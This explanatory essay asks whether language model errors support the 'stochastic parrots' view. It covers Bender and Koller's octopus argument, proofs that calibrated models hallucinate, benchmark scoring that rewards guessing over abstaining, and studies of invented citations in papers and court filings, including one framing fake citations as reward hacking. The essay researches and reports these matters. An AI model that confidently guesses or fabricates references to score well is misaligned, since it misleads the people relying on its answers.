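# Language Model Errors as Evidence for the Stochastic Parrots View

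## What the stochastic parrots view claims and how errors are used to support it

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually train further to answer questions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Critics call such a model a "stochastic parrot" to express the view that it recombines linguistic forms by probability, without reference to meaning (*stochastic* means involving chance). The linguist Emily M. Bender and three co-authors introduced the term in a 2021 paper about the dangers of ever larger models. The phrase is now widely used outside computer science.

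People who hold this view, or something close to it, often support it by citing mistakes. A chatbot cites a court case that does not exist, miscounts the letters in a common word, or changes its answer when someone rewords the question, and the mistake seems to show that the model was only predicting text. Whether that is a good inference depends on what the view claims, because people use the phrase "stochastic parrots" for at least three different claims, and an error directly tests only one of them.

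### How a language model is built

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of France is", a decent model assigns most of the probability to "Paris". A program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Repeating these steps produces every answer, regardless of length.

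The probabilities come from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Developers feed the network existing text and adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its output; GPT-3, an OpenAI model of 2020, has 175 billion) so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The model's probability for a whole text is the product of these single steps:

p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

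Pretraining pushes this number up, on average, over an enormous collection of documents.

A model at this stage continues text, so it may follow a question with four more questions, as a quiz sheet would, instead of answering it. Post-training is everything that developers do afterwards to change this. They train the model on examples of instructions with good responses, and they reward outputs that human raters prefer. Since about 2024, many developers have added reasoning training, which rewards correct final answers and so teaches the model to write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before it answers. Developers also connect models to tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code. The surrounding software runs the search or calculation and pastes the result into the model's input as more tokens.

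Critics formed the stochastic parrots view when the leading models had gone through little besides pretraining. A typical chatbot of 2026 has gone through all of these stages and also has tools.

### Form, meaning and an octopus

The main argument behind the phrase "stochastic parrots" appeared a year before the phrase did, in Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) in 2020. *Climbing towards NLU* objects to researchers describing models such as Google's BERT as "understanding" or "comprehending" text, and bases its case on definitions of form and meaning. Form is any observable realization of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file, or movements of the mouth or hands. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language, namely what a speaker wants to get across. In symbols, it is a set M ⊆ E × I of pairs (e, i), where e is an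 expression and i is a communicative intent that someone can use e to evoke. To understand an expression is to recover i from e. For example, a listener understands "Open the window!" by working out that the speaker wants this window open now.

Bender and Koller add a second relation, which pairs each expression with its conventional meaning, the part of its meaning that stays constant across speakers and occasions. This relation also connects language to something outside it, because a conventional meaning must be testable for truth against a world.

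The argument is that a language model's training data contain only expressions, and expressions alone do not carry enough signal to learn which intents or conventional meanings go with them. So a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, however much data it gets.

The octopus is there to make the point vivid. Two English speakers, A and B, live stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph over an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English but is very good at statistical patterns, and after enough listening it can predict B's replies accurately. One day O cuts the cable and starts to answer A in B's place. For small talk, Bender and Koller allow, this may work. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult, O can get away with "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that a lot and because A does all the work of reading sense into it.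 Then an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for help in making a weapon. O has never come across a bear or a stick, cannot tell which things the words pick out, and has nothing useful to send. (Bender and Koller tried a similar plea on GPT-2, an OpenAI model of 2019. It produced "You're not going to get away with this!")

A companion example uses the programming language Java instead of English, and takes the meaning of a program to be the function it computes. A hypothetical model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a large public store of programs. It sees only the text of the programs, never a compiler or a sample of any program's inputs and outputs.

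The Java example also shows a limit of the argument. Bender and Koller use "language model" for any system trained *only* on string prediction. Developers now routinely run the code that a model writes and reward the model when the code passes its tests, which provides the information that the Java example withholds. A passed test may not be the right kind of contact with the world, and it is certainly not a speaker's intent. Still, the argument as written fits the models of 2019 better than those of 2026, and applying it to the newer models requires an extra step in the reasoning.

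### The 2021 definition

The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). Much of the paper is about other concerns, such as prejudice in web text, datasets too big to document, and research effort that might have gone elsewhere. The definition comes at the end of a passage on why machine text looks coherent. Bender and colleagues argue that readers automatically build a partial picture of whoever wrote a text and what that person was trying to convey. In their view, a language model produces text without communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind, so the coherence comes from the reader. They define the model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to information about how likely they are to combine, and "without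 any reference to meaning".

The 2021 definition is about recombination, but popular versions often turn it into a claim about repetition. El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), an interview with Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna about their book *The AI Con*, introduces the metaphor as the idea that models probabilistically repeat the data they trained on. A single sentence that nobody had written before would refute that version. New sentences are compatible with the 2021 definition because stitching routinely produces them.

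Sympathetic readers also disagree about how much the passage commits its authors to. Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, goes through it sentence by sentence. He accepts that the model has no message of its own to send. He is less sure that no model of the reader's state of mind lies behind the text, because post-training with human raters looks to him like an industry tuning text to an imagined reader. He also notes an easy objection to the statement that the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener", which is that much of the web is people doing exactly that. He answers that the data preserve the form of those exchanges but lose the intent. He takes "stochastic parrots" to refer to fluent text with no informed intention and no accountability, and grants that this may not match the original claim.

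### Three claims under one phrase

Some of these statements describe a mechanism. For example, Bender (2024), in *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*, told an audience at Harvey Mudd College that a large language model learns only which letters and punctuation are likely to come next. One can check such a description by examining how developers train the model and what happens inside it when it runs.

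Others claim that the model lacks understanding, in that it does not grasp meaning, has no intent, or has no mind. The encyclopedia article *Stochastic parrot* makes this claim central, describing models as mimicking text "without real understanding". Whether the claim is true depends heavily on what "understanding" means. Under Bender and Koller's definition, which requires recovering a speaker's intent, one can reach this conclusion without testing any models. Someone who thinks of understanding as a set of abilities will want to see test results.

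Some of the view's claims are predictions of failure. Bender and Koller wrote that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", and they made at least one concrete prediction, about sums as simple as "three plus five equals". Errors bear directly on these predictions, but further premises are needed to connect them to the view's description of the mechanism or its thesis about understanding.

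Each of the three claims could be true without the others, though the same people often assert all of them. A system could work by next-token prediction and still understand, if good enough prediction requires understanding. A system could also understand nothing and pass every test people devise, like the man in John Searle's Chinese Room, who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook but doesn't know a word of the language.

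Bender herself does not base the thesis about understanding on test scores. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (January 2026), Bender and Inie wrote that even "the most flawless execution" of a task that people associate with intelligence would not make a system intelligent. They also denied that these systems make "mistakes" at all, because the word implies that the system was trying to get it right. Anyone who holds this position consistently does not need errors as evidence, and their case would not weaken if the errors disappeared.

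The octopus test fits the same pattern. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate that followed the 2020 paper, calls the test illustrative and not diagnostic. Bender and Koller infer that the octopus will fail some unspecified test because it lacks meaning, rather than inferring that it lacks meaning because it failed a test. In the online discussion at the conference, Koller said that "unrestricted communication will eventually expose" the learner. This is a weak prediction because no finite run of successes can refute it, since the learner could always fail the next question. Bender said in the same discussion that whether the octopus could fool anyone wasn't really the point; she wanted to show what was missing from its input.

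Emily Bender's lecture at Harvey Mudd on 12 November 2024 fits poorly with the points above. One slide reads, "When the output is correct, this is just by chance". According to *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, a report in the student newspaper The Student Life, she added that one might as well ask a Magic 8 ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random.

The speaker's claim that correct outputs are right "by chance" probably means that nothing in the process is designed to make the output true, so a true output is a by-product of plausible wording. The same slide imagines a chatbot search system that is correct 95% of the time and calls it arguably more dangerous than one that is correct half the time, presumably because people would stop checking. Someone who allows for 95% accuracy does not mean that the system is guessing. Read this way, the claim is again about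 mechanism, and accuracy alone would not refute it. Taken literally, the claim can be tested with an exam. Chance on a four-option exam is 25%, and a model that scores 90% over hundreds of new questions is not guessing. But an audience hears the comparison to a Magic 8 ball and expects the model to be right about as often as the toy.

### Who does argue from errors

Many people use language model errors as evidence for the stochastic parrots view, starting with Bender, Gebru and colleagues in the paper that introduced the phrase. In their section on research effort, they wrote that no actual language understanding takes place when models do well on tests of understanding, and that "careful manipulation of the test data" can show this. Bender and Koller had already described two such experiments. Niven and Kao (2019) examined BERT's surprisingly good scores on a test of argument comprehension.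 They added copies of the test items with one piece negated, so that telltale words no longer indicated the right answer, and BERT's score fell to chance. McCoy and colleagues (2019) used a task in which the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another. BERT had relied on word overlap between the two sentences, and it scored well below chance on pairs where overlap is misleading, such as "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" and "The judge thanked the lawyer."

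These experiments are better evidence than an anecdote about a silly answer, because each one identifies the shortcut and shows that the score collapses without it. But they tested only one early model, and the 2021 paper draws a conclusion about the whole approach. It also treats successes differently from errors, saying that a model that does well on such tests may have manipulated form well enough to "cheat its way through".

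Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull made a related case to a much larger readership in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, a New York Times essay of March 2023. They argued that machine learning programs pick up patterns without the rules that explain them. For example, "John is too stubborn to talk to" means that there is no point in talking to John. A program may instead take it to mean that John won't talk to people, by analogy with "John ate", which means that John ate something. Their argument relies on an expected error, since they reported no test in which a program had misread the sentence this way.

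The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has collected errors for years. In 2020, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 short stories to finish and published the results in MIT Technology Review as *GPT-3, Bloviator*. In one story, a thirsty person absent-mindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, sniffs it and drinks it. GPT-3 wrote that the drinker then died. Marcus and Davis concluded that the model had no idea what it was talking about.

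Marcus and Bender differ on why language models fall short of understanding, though readers often group them together and Bender and Koller quote with approval a 2018 remark by Marcus on how far such systems were from understanding running prose. Marcus locates the fault in the design. He thinks that networks which learn only from statistical patterns need explicit symbols, rules and models of the world, and he has long argued for hybrids that combine the two. He treats machine understanding as an engineering goal that the field is pursuing badly, and he uses errors to measure the shortfall, so a pure language model that stopped making them would challenge his view. Bender locates the gap in what the training data contain and in the absence of anyone who means anything by the text, and a better score would change neither.

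The press usually draws the inference in one step. *Loros estocásticos*, a column in the Mexican newspaper Noroeste, distinguishes simulating comprehension from comprehending, then states that the difference becomes visible when models produce hallucinations, which are fluent false statements presented as fact. *The Great A.I. Hallucination*, a New Republic podcast episode with Bender among the guests, opens with a law professor who asked ChatGPT for lawyers accused of sexual harassment. The chatbot's list included a prominent colleague and cited a Washington Post article about the supposed incident, but the article did not exist and the accusation was false. The hosts present the case as a lesson in the "real limits" of the technology. According to El País, *The AI Con* also argues that AI is wrong more often than people admit. Bender and Hanna can say that without contradicting themselves,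 since frequent errors are a good reason not to buy a product whatever one thinks about meaning.

### The argument from errors, written out

Nobody quoted above sets the inference out in full. A version that would actually support its conclusion needs something like these steps:

1. Language models make errors of certain striking kinds: they invent citations, fail to reverse facts they have learned, miscount letters, get sums wrong, and change their answers when the wording of a question changes.
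2. The models make these errors because they work by predicting text from patterns of form, and not for some other reason.
3. A system that understood the material would not make errors of these kinds under the same conditions.
4. The errors last. Larger models, further training and tools do not remove them, unless they turn the model into a different kind of system.
5. So language models only recombine forms, and do not understand what they produce.

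Critics rarely defend more than the observation that the errors occur. This is easy to defend, but it still requires a date and the name of a model, because a chatbot's glaring mistake in 2023 shows something about that particular chatbot.

Linguists distinguish competence, what a system can do in principle, from performance, what it does on a given occasion under given limits. This distinction complicates the inference from a model's errors to a lack of understanding. In an example from *To Dissect an Octopus*, Allyson Ettinger had BERT fill in the blank in "A robin is not a ___", and its top suggestions were "robin" and "bird". BERT was trained to fill gaps in text and had not been asked for true statements, so these answers may not show ignorance about robins. The essay suggests that BERT may lack "desire" rather than ability, but warns that both words are metaphors.

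The errors have to last because the conclusion is about token predictors in general. If an error disappears from later models that still work by predicting tokens, it wasn't a sign of token prediction itself. A defender can reply that the newer model only hides the gap, for instance by using a calculator, and that reply has to be judged case by case.

A more modest form of the argument drops the word "would not" and speaks of odds. Observing an error E changes the odds that a model lacks understanding as follows:

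odds after E = odds before E × P(E | no understanding) / P(E | understanding)

If a kind of error is four times as likely from a system without understanding as from one with it, seeing that error multiplies the odds that the system lacks understanding by four. If people who understand the subject make the same error just as often, the ratio is one and the error provides no evidence, however absurd it looks. A few counterexamples don't necessarily defeat this probabilistic version of the argument, and it lets some kinds of error count for more than others. It also makes the cause of an error hard to ignore. A false statement might come from text prediction itself, from scoring rules that reward guessing over admitting ignorance, or from tokens that hide a word's spelling, and only some of these causes have anything to do with meaning.

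## Why a system trained to predict text states falsehoods

Text prediction causes some false statements, and mathematical work beginning with Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) describes which ones to expect. Kalai and Vempala studied facts that no rule predicts, such as who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday. They proved that a model that predicts text well will, after pretraining, make up such facts at about the rate at which they appear exactly once in its training data, even if every sentence in that data is true.

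Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the proof to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They also tried to explain why so many falsehoods remain after later training. Nature published the peer-reviewed version in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Three of the four authors did the work at OpenAI, which has an interest in how people explain its products' errors, but anyone can check the proofs.

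"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses a birthday as its standard example. In May 2025, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, was asked three times for Adam Tauman Kalai's date of birth and told to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

### From writing statements to judging them

The 2025 proof compares writing with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. It divides all the plausible texts that a model might produce into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it assigns to texts in E.

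Now imagine a quiz. Half of its items come from the same source as the training data, so they are all valid by assumption. The other half are random picks from E. The quiz-taker has to label each item "valid" or "error". Any language model can take this quiz without extra training, because it already assigns a probability to every text. One simply counts a text as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as "error" otherwise. If q is the share of items that the model labels wrongly, then

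err ≥ 2q − |V|/|E| − δ

The second term is small whenever there are far more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures calibration, which is how well a predictor's probabilities match what happens. When a calibrated weather forecaster predicts a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. Here δ is the gap between the total probability that the model assigns to the texts above the threshold and the total probability of those texts under the real source.

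The inequality follows from the two ways the model can misclassify a text in the quiz. If it accepts a false text, it must give that text a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|, while the text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the quiz. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to q. If the model rejects valid texts, it has given low probability to texts that people really write. A calibrated model puts about as much total probability below the threshold as the real source does, but valid texts below the threshold can account for at most |V|/|E| of it, so the rest must fall on errors.

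### The birthday example in numbers

Take one person whose birthday appears nowhere in the training data, and leave out 29 February and the option of declining to answer. There are 365 possible statements, one valid and 364 false. A model with nothing to go on gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so on the quiz it rejects every date, which is correct for the false half of the items and wrong for the true half. Hence q = 1/2. No text exceeds the threshold, so δ = 0, and the bound is

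err ≥ 2 × 1/2 − 1/364 − 0 ≈ 99.7%

Direct calculation gives nearly the same answer, since a random date is wrong 364 times in 365.

How often a model meets such a person depends on how much is missing from its training data, and facts that occur once provide an estimate of that. The method goes back to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species she has seen only once, then about a fifth of her future sightings will probably be of species new to her. Let sr be the share of the N training statements that concern something mentioned exactly once. For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that with at least 99% probability

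err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Suppose the training data contain a billion statements of birthdays, and 200 million of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. Then sr is 20%. The second term subtracts about 0.55 percentage points (the 2 is there because the true date and "I don't know" both count as valid), and the third subtracts about 0.5. A calibrated model will therefore get at least 18.9% of birthdays wrong, if questions arrive in the same proportions as in the training data. With only 10,000 statements and the same sr, the third term would be about 90 points, so the bound would be negative and give no information about the error rate.

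Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated algorithm that memorizes every birthday in its training data, including those that appear only once, and errs only on people whose birthdays are missing. Its error rate is still about 20%, because the number of facts that appear once indicates how many others are missing from the data. The result therefore does not imply that models get the once-mentioned facts wrong.

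### Where the bound applies

Two of the assumptions make the model's task easier: the training data contain no errors, and each fact can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect real models to do worse because neither assumption holds for them.

The assumption that facts are arbitrary restricts the result much more. Country capitals appear repeatedly in the training data, so the singleton rate sr is zero and the bound sets no minimum error rate. Models do rarely get capitals wrong. Kalai and Vempala also found no statistical reason for a model to fail at arithmetic, since rules determine the answers, or to invent citations, since most publications are mentioned in many places. Those errors need another explanation, such as a network that stores titles less reliably than a database would.

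The 2023 bound also relies on assumptions about how likely each unseen statement is. According to *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical follow-up, without one of these assumptions the correction term grows with the size of the training corpus until the bound becomes vacuous.

Calibration matters most for what one can conclude about chatbots. Pretraining tends to produce it. If a model gave the texts above the threshold too little probability as a group, scaling that group up slightly would improve its predictions, and pretraining keeps making such improvements until it runs out of them. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 fit this: before reinforcement learning, the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, and afterwards the match was worse. (Kalai and Vempala caution that choosing among four options differs from writing free text.)

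The "must" in the 2023 title applies to pretrained models. Kalai and colleagues note that one could easily build a system that never hallucinates by combining a database of questions and answers with a calculator and having it say "I don't know" to everything else. This system would be a badly calibrated predictor of text, because people do not write like that.

### What the bound implies about understanding

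Critics who attribute these errors to text prediction are partly right. When the data do not contain a person's birthday, a false date in the correct format is as good a prediction as any other. But the inequality involves only probabilities and counts of texts, so it holds regardless of how the model arrives at its probabilities. It applies both to a crude table of word frequencies and to a system that understands well what birthdays are.

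The tendency to state falsehoods does not depend on producing one word at a time. Any probability distribution over whole documents also gives a distribution over next words, and Kalai and colleagues remark that human speakers produce one word at a time too. Kalai and Vempala expected that even an ideal, superintelligent model would hallucinate if its goal were predictive accuracy. Predictors with and without understanding would both get birthdays wrong if those birthdays were missing from their training data. The two probabilities in the odds formula for the argument from errors are therefore about equal, and these errors barely change the odds.

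A critic can fairly reply that people who understand a question but don't know the answer usually say so. The evidence that a model lacks understanding would then be its confident guess, rather than its gap in knowledge. Whether language models inevitably guess this way depends on what happens after pretraining.

### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame scoring for much of the guessing that remains. Most benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including abstention, which means declining to answer. Suppose a model is 25% sure of an answer. Guessing earns it an expected

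0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.25 points

and "I don't know" earns nothing, so it should guess. Even a one-in-365 stab at a birthday beats silence. Now subtract 3 points for each wrong answer and keep zero for abstaining:

0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 3 = −2 points

The same model should now decline. With a penalty of L points, guessing pays only if the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 75% when L is 3. (The 2025 preprint pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, a slip that its own formula exposes and the Nature version corrects.)

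Nine of the ten influential benchmarks the team reviewed, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and SWE-bench (software repairs), gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit at most. Search does not remove the incentive to guess, because a model that finds nothing still scores better by guessing.

For the Nature version, Kalai and colleagues also ran an experiment on SimpleQA, which has 4,326 short factual questions. They had four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) answer each question twice, compare the two answers, and abstain if they disagreed. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% of all questions to 14%, while its correct answers fell only from 49% to 42%, so its wrong answers varied between attempts much more than its correct ones. This version of GPT-5 was much more reliable, but it would score seven points lower in a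 ranking based only on accuracy. The other three models also lost accuracy.

The researchers then told the models how wrong answers would be scored. All four abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points and no consistency check, every model scored below zero, so each would have done better by answering no questions.

This shows that scoring rules can make a useful fix look harmful, and that an instruction alone changes how much models guess. It is weaker evidence that benchmarks *caused* the guessing. The team changed prompts but trained no models, so the study did not compare otherwise identical models trained under different scoring rules. Vempala, in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, described the underlying work as "entirely theoretical".

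### Closed-book tests of facts

If the incentive account is right, models with similar knowledge should differ widely in how often they state falsehoods, depending on how often they abstain. Closed-book tests, in which a model answers without search or documents, can check this. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the preprint, compared two of its small reasoning models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, even though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

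OpenAI's results for reasoning models were mixed up to April 2025. In 2024, its *Introducing SimpleQA* showed that its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, declined to answer more often than the comparable GPT-4o models. In April 2025, OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini reported results on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. The hallucination rate was 16% for o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini.

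Although many people took these numbers as a sign that hallucination was getting worse as models improved, o3 also answered more of the questions correctly than o1, 59% against 47%. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, and so more true ones and more false ones. That fits the incentive account well for o3, but less well for o4-mini, which got only 36% right. OpenAI pointed out that smaller models know less about the world.

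A harder test shows the tradeoff between knowledge and guessing more clearly. For *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, wrote 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The test's net score runs from −100 to 100. A model loses no points for abstaining, and it scores zero if it gives as many right answers as wrong ones. At the launch in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and Gemini 3 Pro led with 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

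The benchmark's hallucination rate has an unusual definition:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

Artificial Analysis excludes the questions a model got right from the denominator, so its rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. OpenAI's error rates on SimpleQA are shares of all questions, so the two rates are not comparable. By the Artificial Analysis definition, o4-mini's 75% would become 99%.

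On 1 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, with 68% of answers correct and a net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions. Its hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, was then about 69% (22 out of 32), though rounding could move this by four points either way. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Carbon also had the highest net score, 54.

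The same arithmetic gives Carbon's approximate split between right, wrong and other answers. The table also shows the average score per hundred questions under different penalties for a wrong answer. The figures can be compared within each test but not between the two tests.

| Test and model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
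| SimpleQA: o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| SimpleQA: gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1: Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 68 | 46 | 2 |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1: Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 59 | 54 | 45 |

Fable answers more questions correctly, while Carbon guesses less often, and which one looks better depends on how much harm an error does. Kalai and colleagues would predict this. A very knowledgeable model can therefore have a high hallucination rate in late 2026. A low rate is not evidence of knowledge either, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

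Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with earlier ones. Still, the top score was 13 on the easier set and 54 on the harder set a year later, which is a large improvement. Confident falsehoods have become less common in the best models, but Fable still gets more than a fifth of these questions wrong.

### Indifference to truth

In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that "hallucination" is the wrong word for a language model's false statements because it suggests that a system which normally perceives the world has misperceived it. They prefer "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used for speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Bullshit in this sense differs from lying, because a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it.

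Hicks and his co-authors distinguish "hard" bullshit, which is intended to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims, from "soft" bullshit, which requires no such intention. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind. On their account, the system produces true and false answers by the same process, whose purpose is to produce convincing text, so a false answer is not a malfunction.

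This description fits the mathematics of pretraining. A calibrated model that writes "3 July" for an unknown birthday has done what its training rewarded. Bender and Inie refuse to call such outputs "mistakes" for a similar reason.

The usual reply is that developers can train a system to abstain, and that a system indifferent to truth would have no basis for choosing when to do so. The benchmark results support this. When Gemini 4 Carbon gave a definite answer, it was right about 93% of the time. If it had declined questions at random, it could presumably have answered about 93% of the whole test correctly, but the most accurate model on record scored 68%. So Carbon mostly declines questions it would have gotten wrong. Something in the system must track how likely its answers are to be true, and researchers have found internal signals of this kind.

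Hicks and his co-authors could accept all of that and still say that the concern for truth belongs to the developers, who rewarded the model for declining. On this view, a model that learns when to write "I don't know" has learned more about which text to produce. The position is coherent, but it defines indifference by a system's attitudes, which abstention rates cannot establish. If "indifferent" instead means that a model states falsehoods as readily as truths, the claim is about behavior, and it fits o4-mini on SimpleQA far better than it fits Carbon.

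## Invented citations in papers and court filings

Probably the best-known language model error comes from *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury suit against an airline. A brief in the case cited court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and in 2023 a federal court in New York imposed sanctions. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) lists later rulings that repeat the court's description of citing fake decisions as "an abuse of the adversary system".

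An invented case looks like a clear example of form without meaning. It has two parties, a volume number, a page and a court in the right order, but the decision doesn't exist. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) interpret invented academic references the same way in *GhostCite*. They write that a model combines likely pieces, such as a famous author and a prestigious conference, and cite Bender and her co-authors for the idea that stochastic parrots prioritize the structure of language over its truth. Mohammad Hosseini and David Resnik, who study research ethics, expect invented references to persist because hallucinating is "inextricably linked to how LLMs operate", according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

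Researchers have counted invented citations both in models' answers to requests for references and in published papers and court filings. The two kinds of count have moved in different directions, so whether the error persists depends on which one is used.

### References from memory

In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics, probably without web search, and looked up all 636 references. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%. Both models are now several generations old.

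Xu and colleagues tested 13 newer models, most of them from 2025. They asked each model for fixed numbers of references in 40 areas of computer science, then searched for the titles in bibliographic databases and on the web. The share of invented references ranged from 14% for DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. It was 22% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 51% for GPT-5.

Search was on in half of these runs, and the published rates appear to pool both halves, because 120 references × 40 areas × 3 batch sizes × 2 search settings comes to 28,800, the total for Claude. Xu and colleagues found no consistent effect of search, but they turned it on together with a prompt to reason step by step, so a benefit from one could have hidden a harm from the other.

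Some details fit the stochastic parrots view well. Grok 4 Fast invented all its references on artificial intelligence, mostly by recombining the example papers in the prompt. Across all the models, 28% of references dated 2000 were fake, compared with 99% of those dated 2025, a year that most of the training data barely covered. The titles that recurred across runs were famous, and real references recurred more often than invented ones. The models seem to reproduce well-known works they have memorized and make up plausible references for the rest.

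Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the most recent large test in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published biomedical papers and asked the models, with search off, to supply it in full. Of the 24,518 responses, 55% named a paper that does not exist, compared with 35% for the five models released in 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10%, but it declined 52% of the requests, and 21% of the references it did give were to papers that do not exist.

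These rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary use. In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference that Topaz and colleagues removed was itself a fake they had found in print. The models had no real reference to recover in those passages, though a real paper might have suited the text. They rarely reproduced the published fake and usually made up a different one.

In the same study, when a response named a real paper with a working identifier, the journal was right 97% of the time and the year 96%, but the author list was right only 52% of the time. The wrong lists typically had the correct first author followed by invented names. Few errors fit the idea of stitching together likely forms so closely. The error rate also varies widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 found real papers about equally often (77% and 78%), but Sonnet got the author list right for 29% of them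 and Opus for 79%.

Newer models do not always invent fewer legal citations, at least among those that have been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues gave eight of these models 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 case citations. It is unclear whether search was on. They counted a citation as invented if the case did not exist or if the volume and page belonged to a different case. The rate fell from about 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.2% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.6% for GPT-5.1. A shift to obscure cases does not explain the rise, because the GPT-4o models cited the least famous cases.

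Citation errors also vary with how strongly a prompt asks for references. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, generated 36 academic-style documents with four systems. Stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid references, while unconstrained prompts more often produced unsupported claims. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) found that legal questions had the lowest rate of invented citations under every kind of prompt except one that signaled citations were expected. The legal rate was low partly because the scoring did not count a citation as invented if nobody could check it.

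### References with web search

Most people who ask a chatbot for sources in 2026 use one that can search the web. Two studies from April 2026 tested such systems with search on throughout, though each measured something slightly different from what the studies above measured.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for a complete reference. Because the papers exist, this tests whether a model can copy a record correctly. The models invented only 1.8% of the individual details, such as page numbers, and left out another 10%, but just 51% of the references were correct in every detail. Accuracy per detail fell from 93% for famous papers to 65% for papers from 2025 and 2026, so search did not fully make up for what the models had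 not learned in training.

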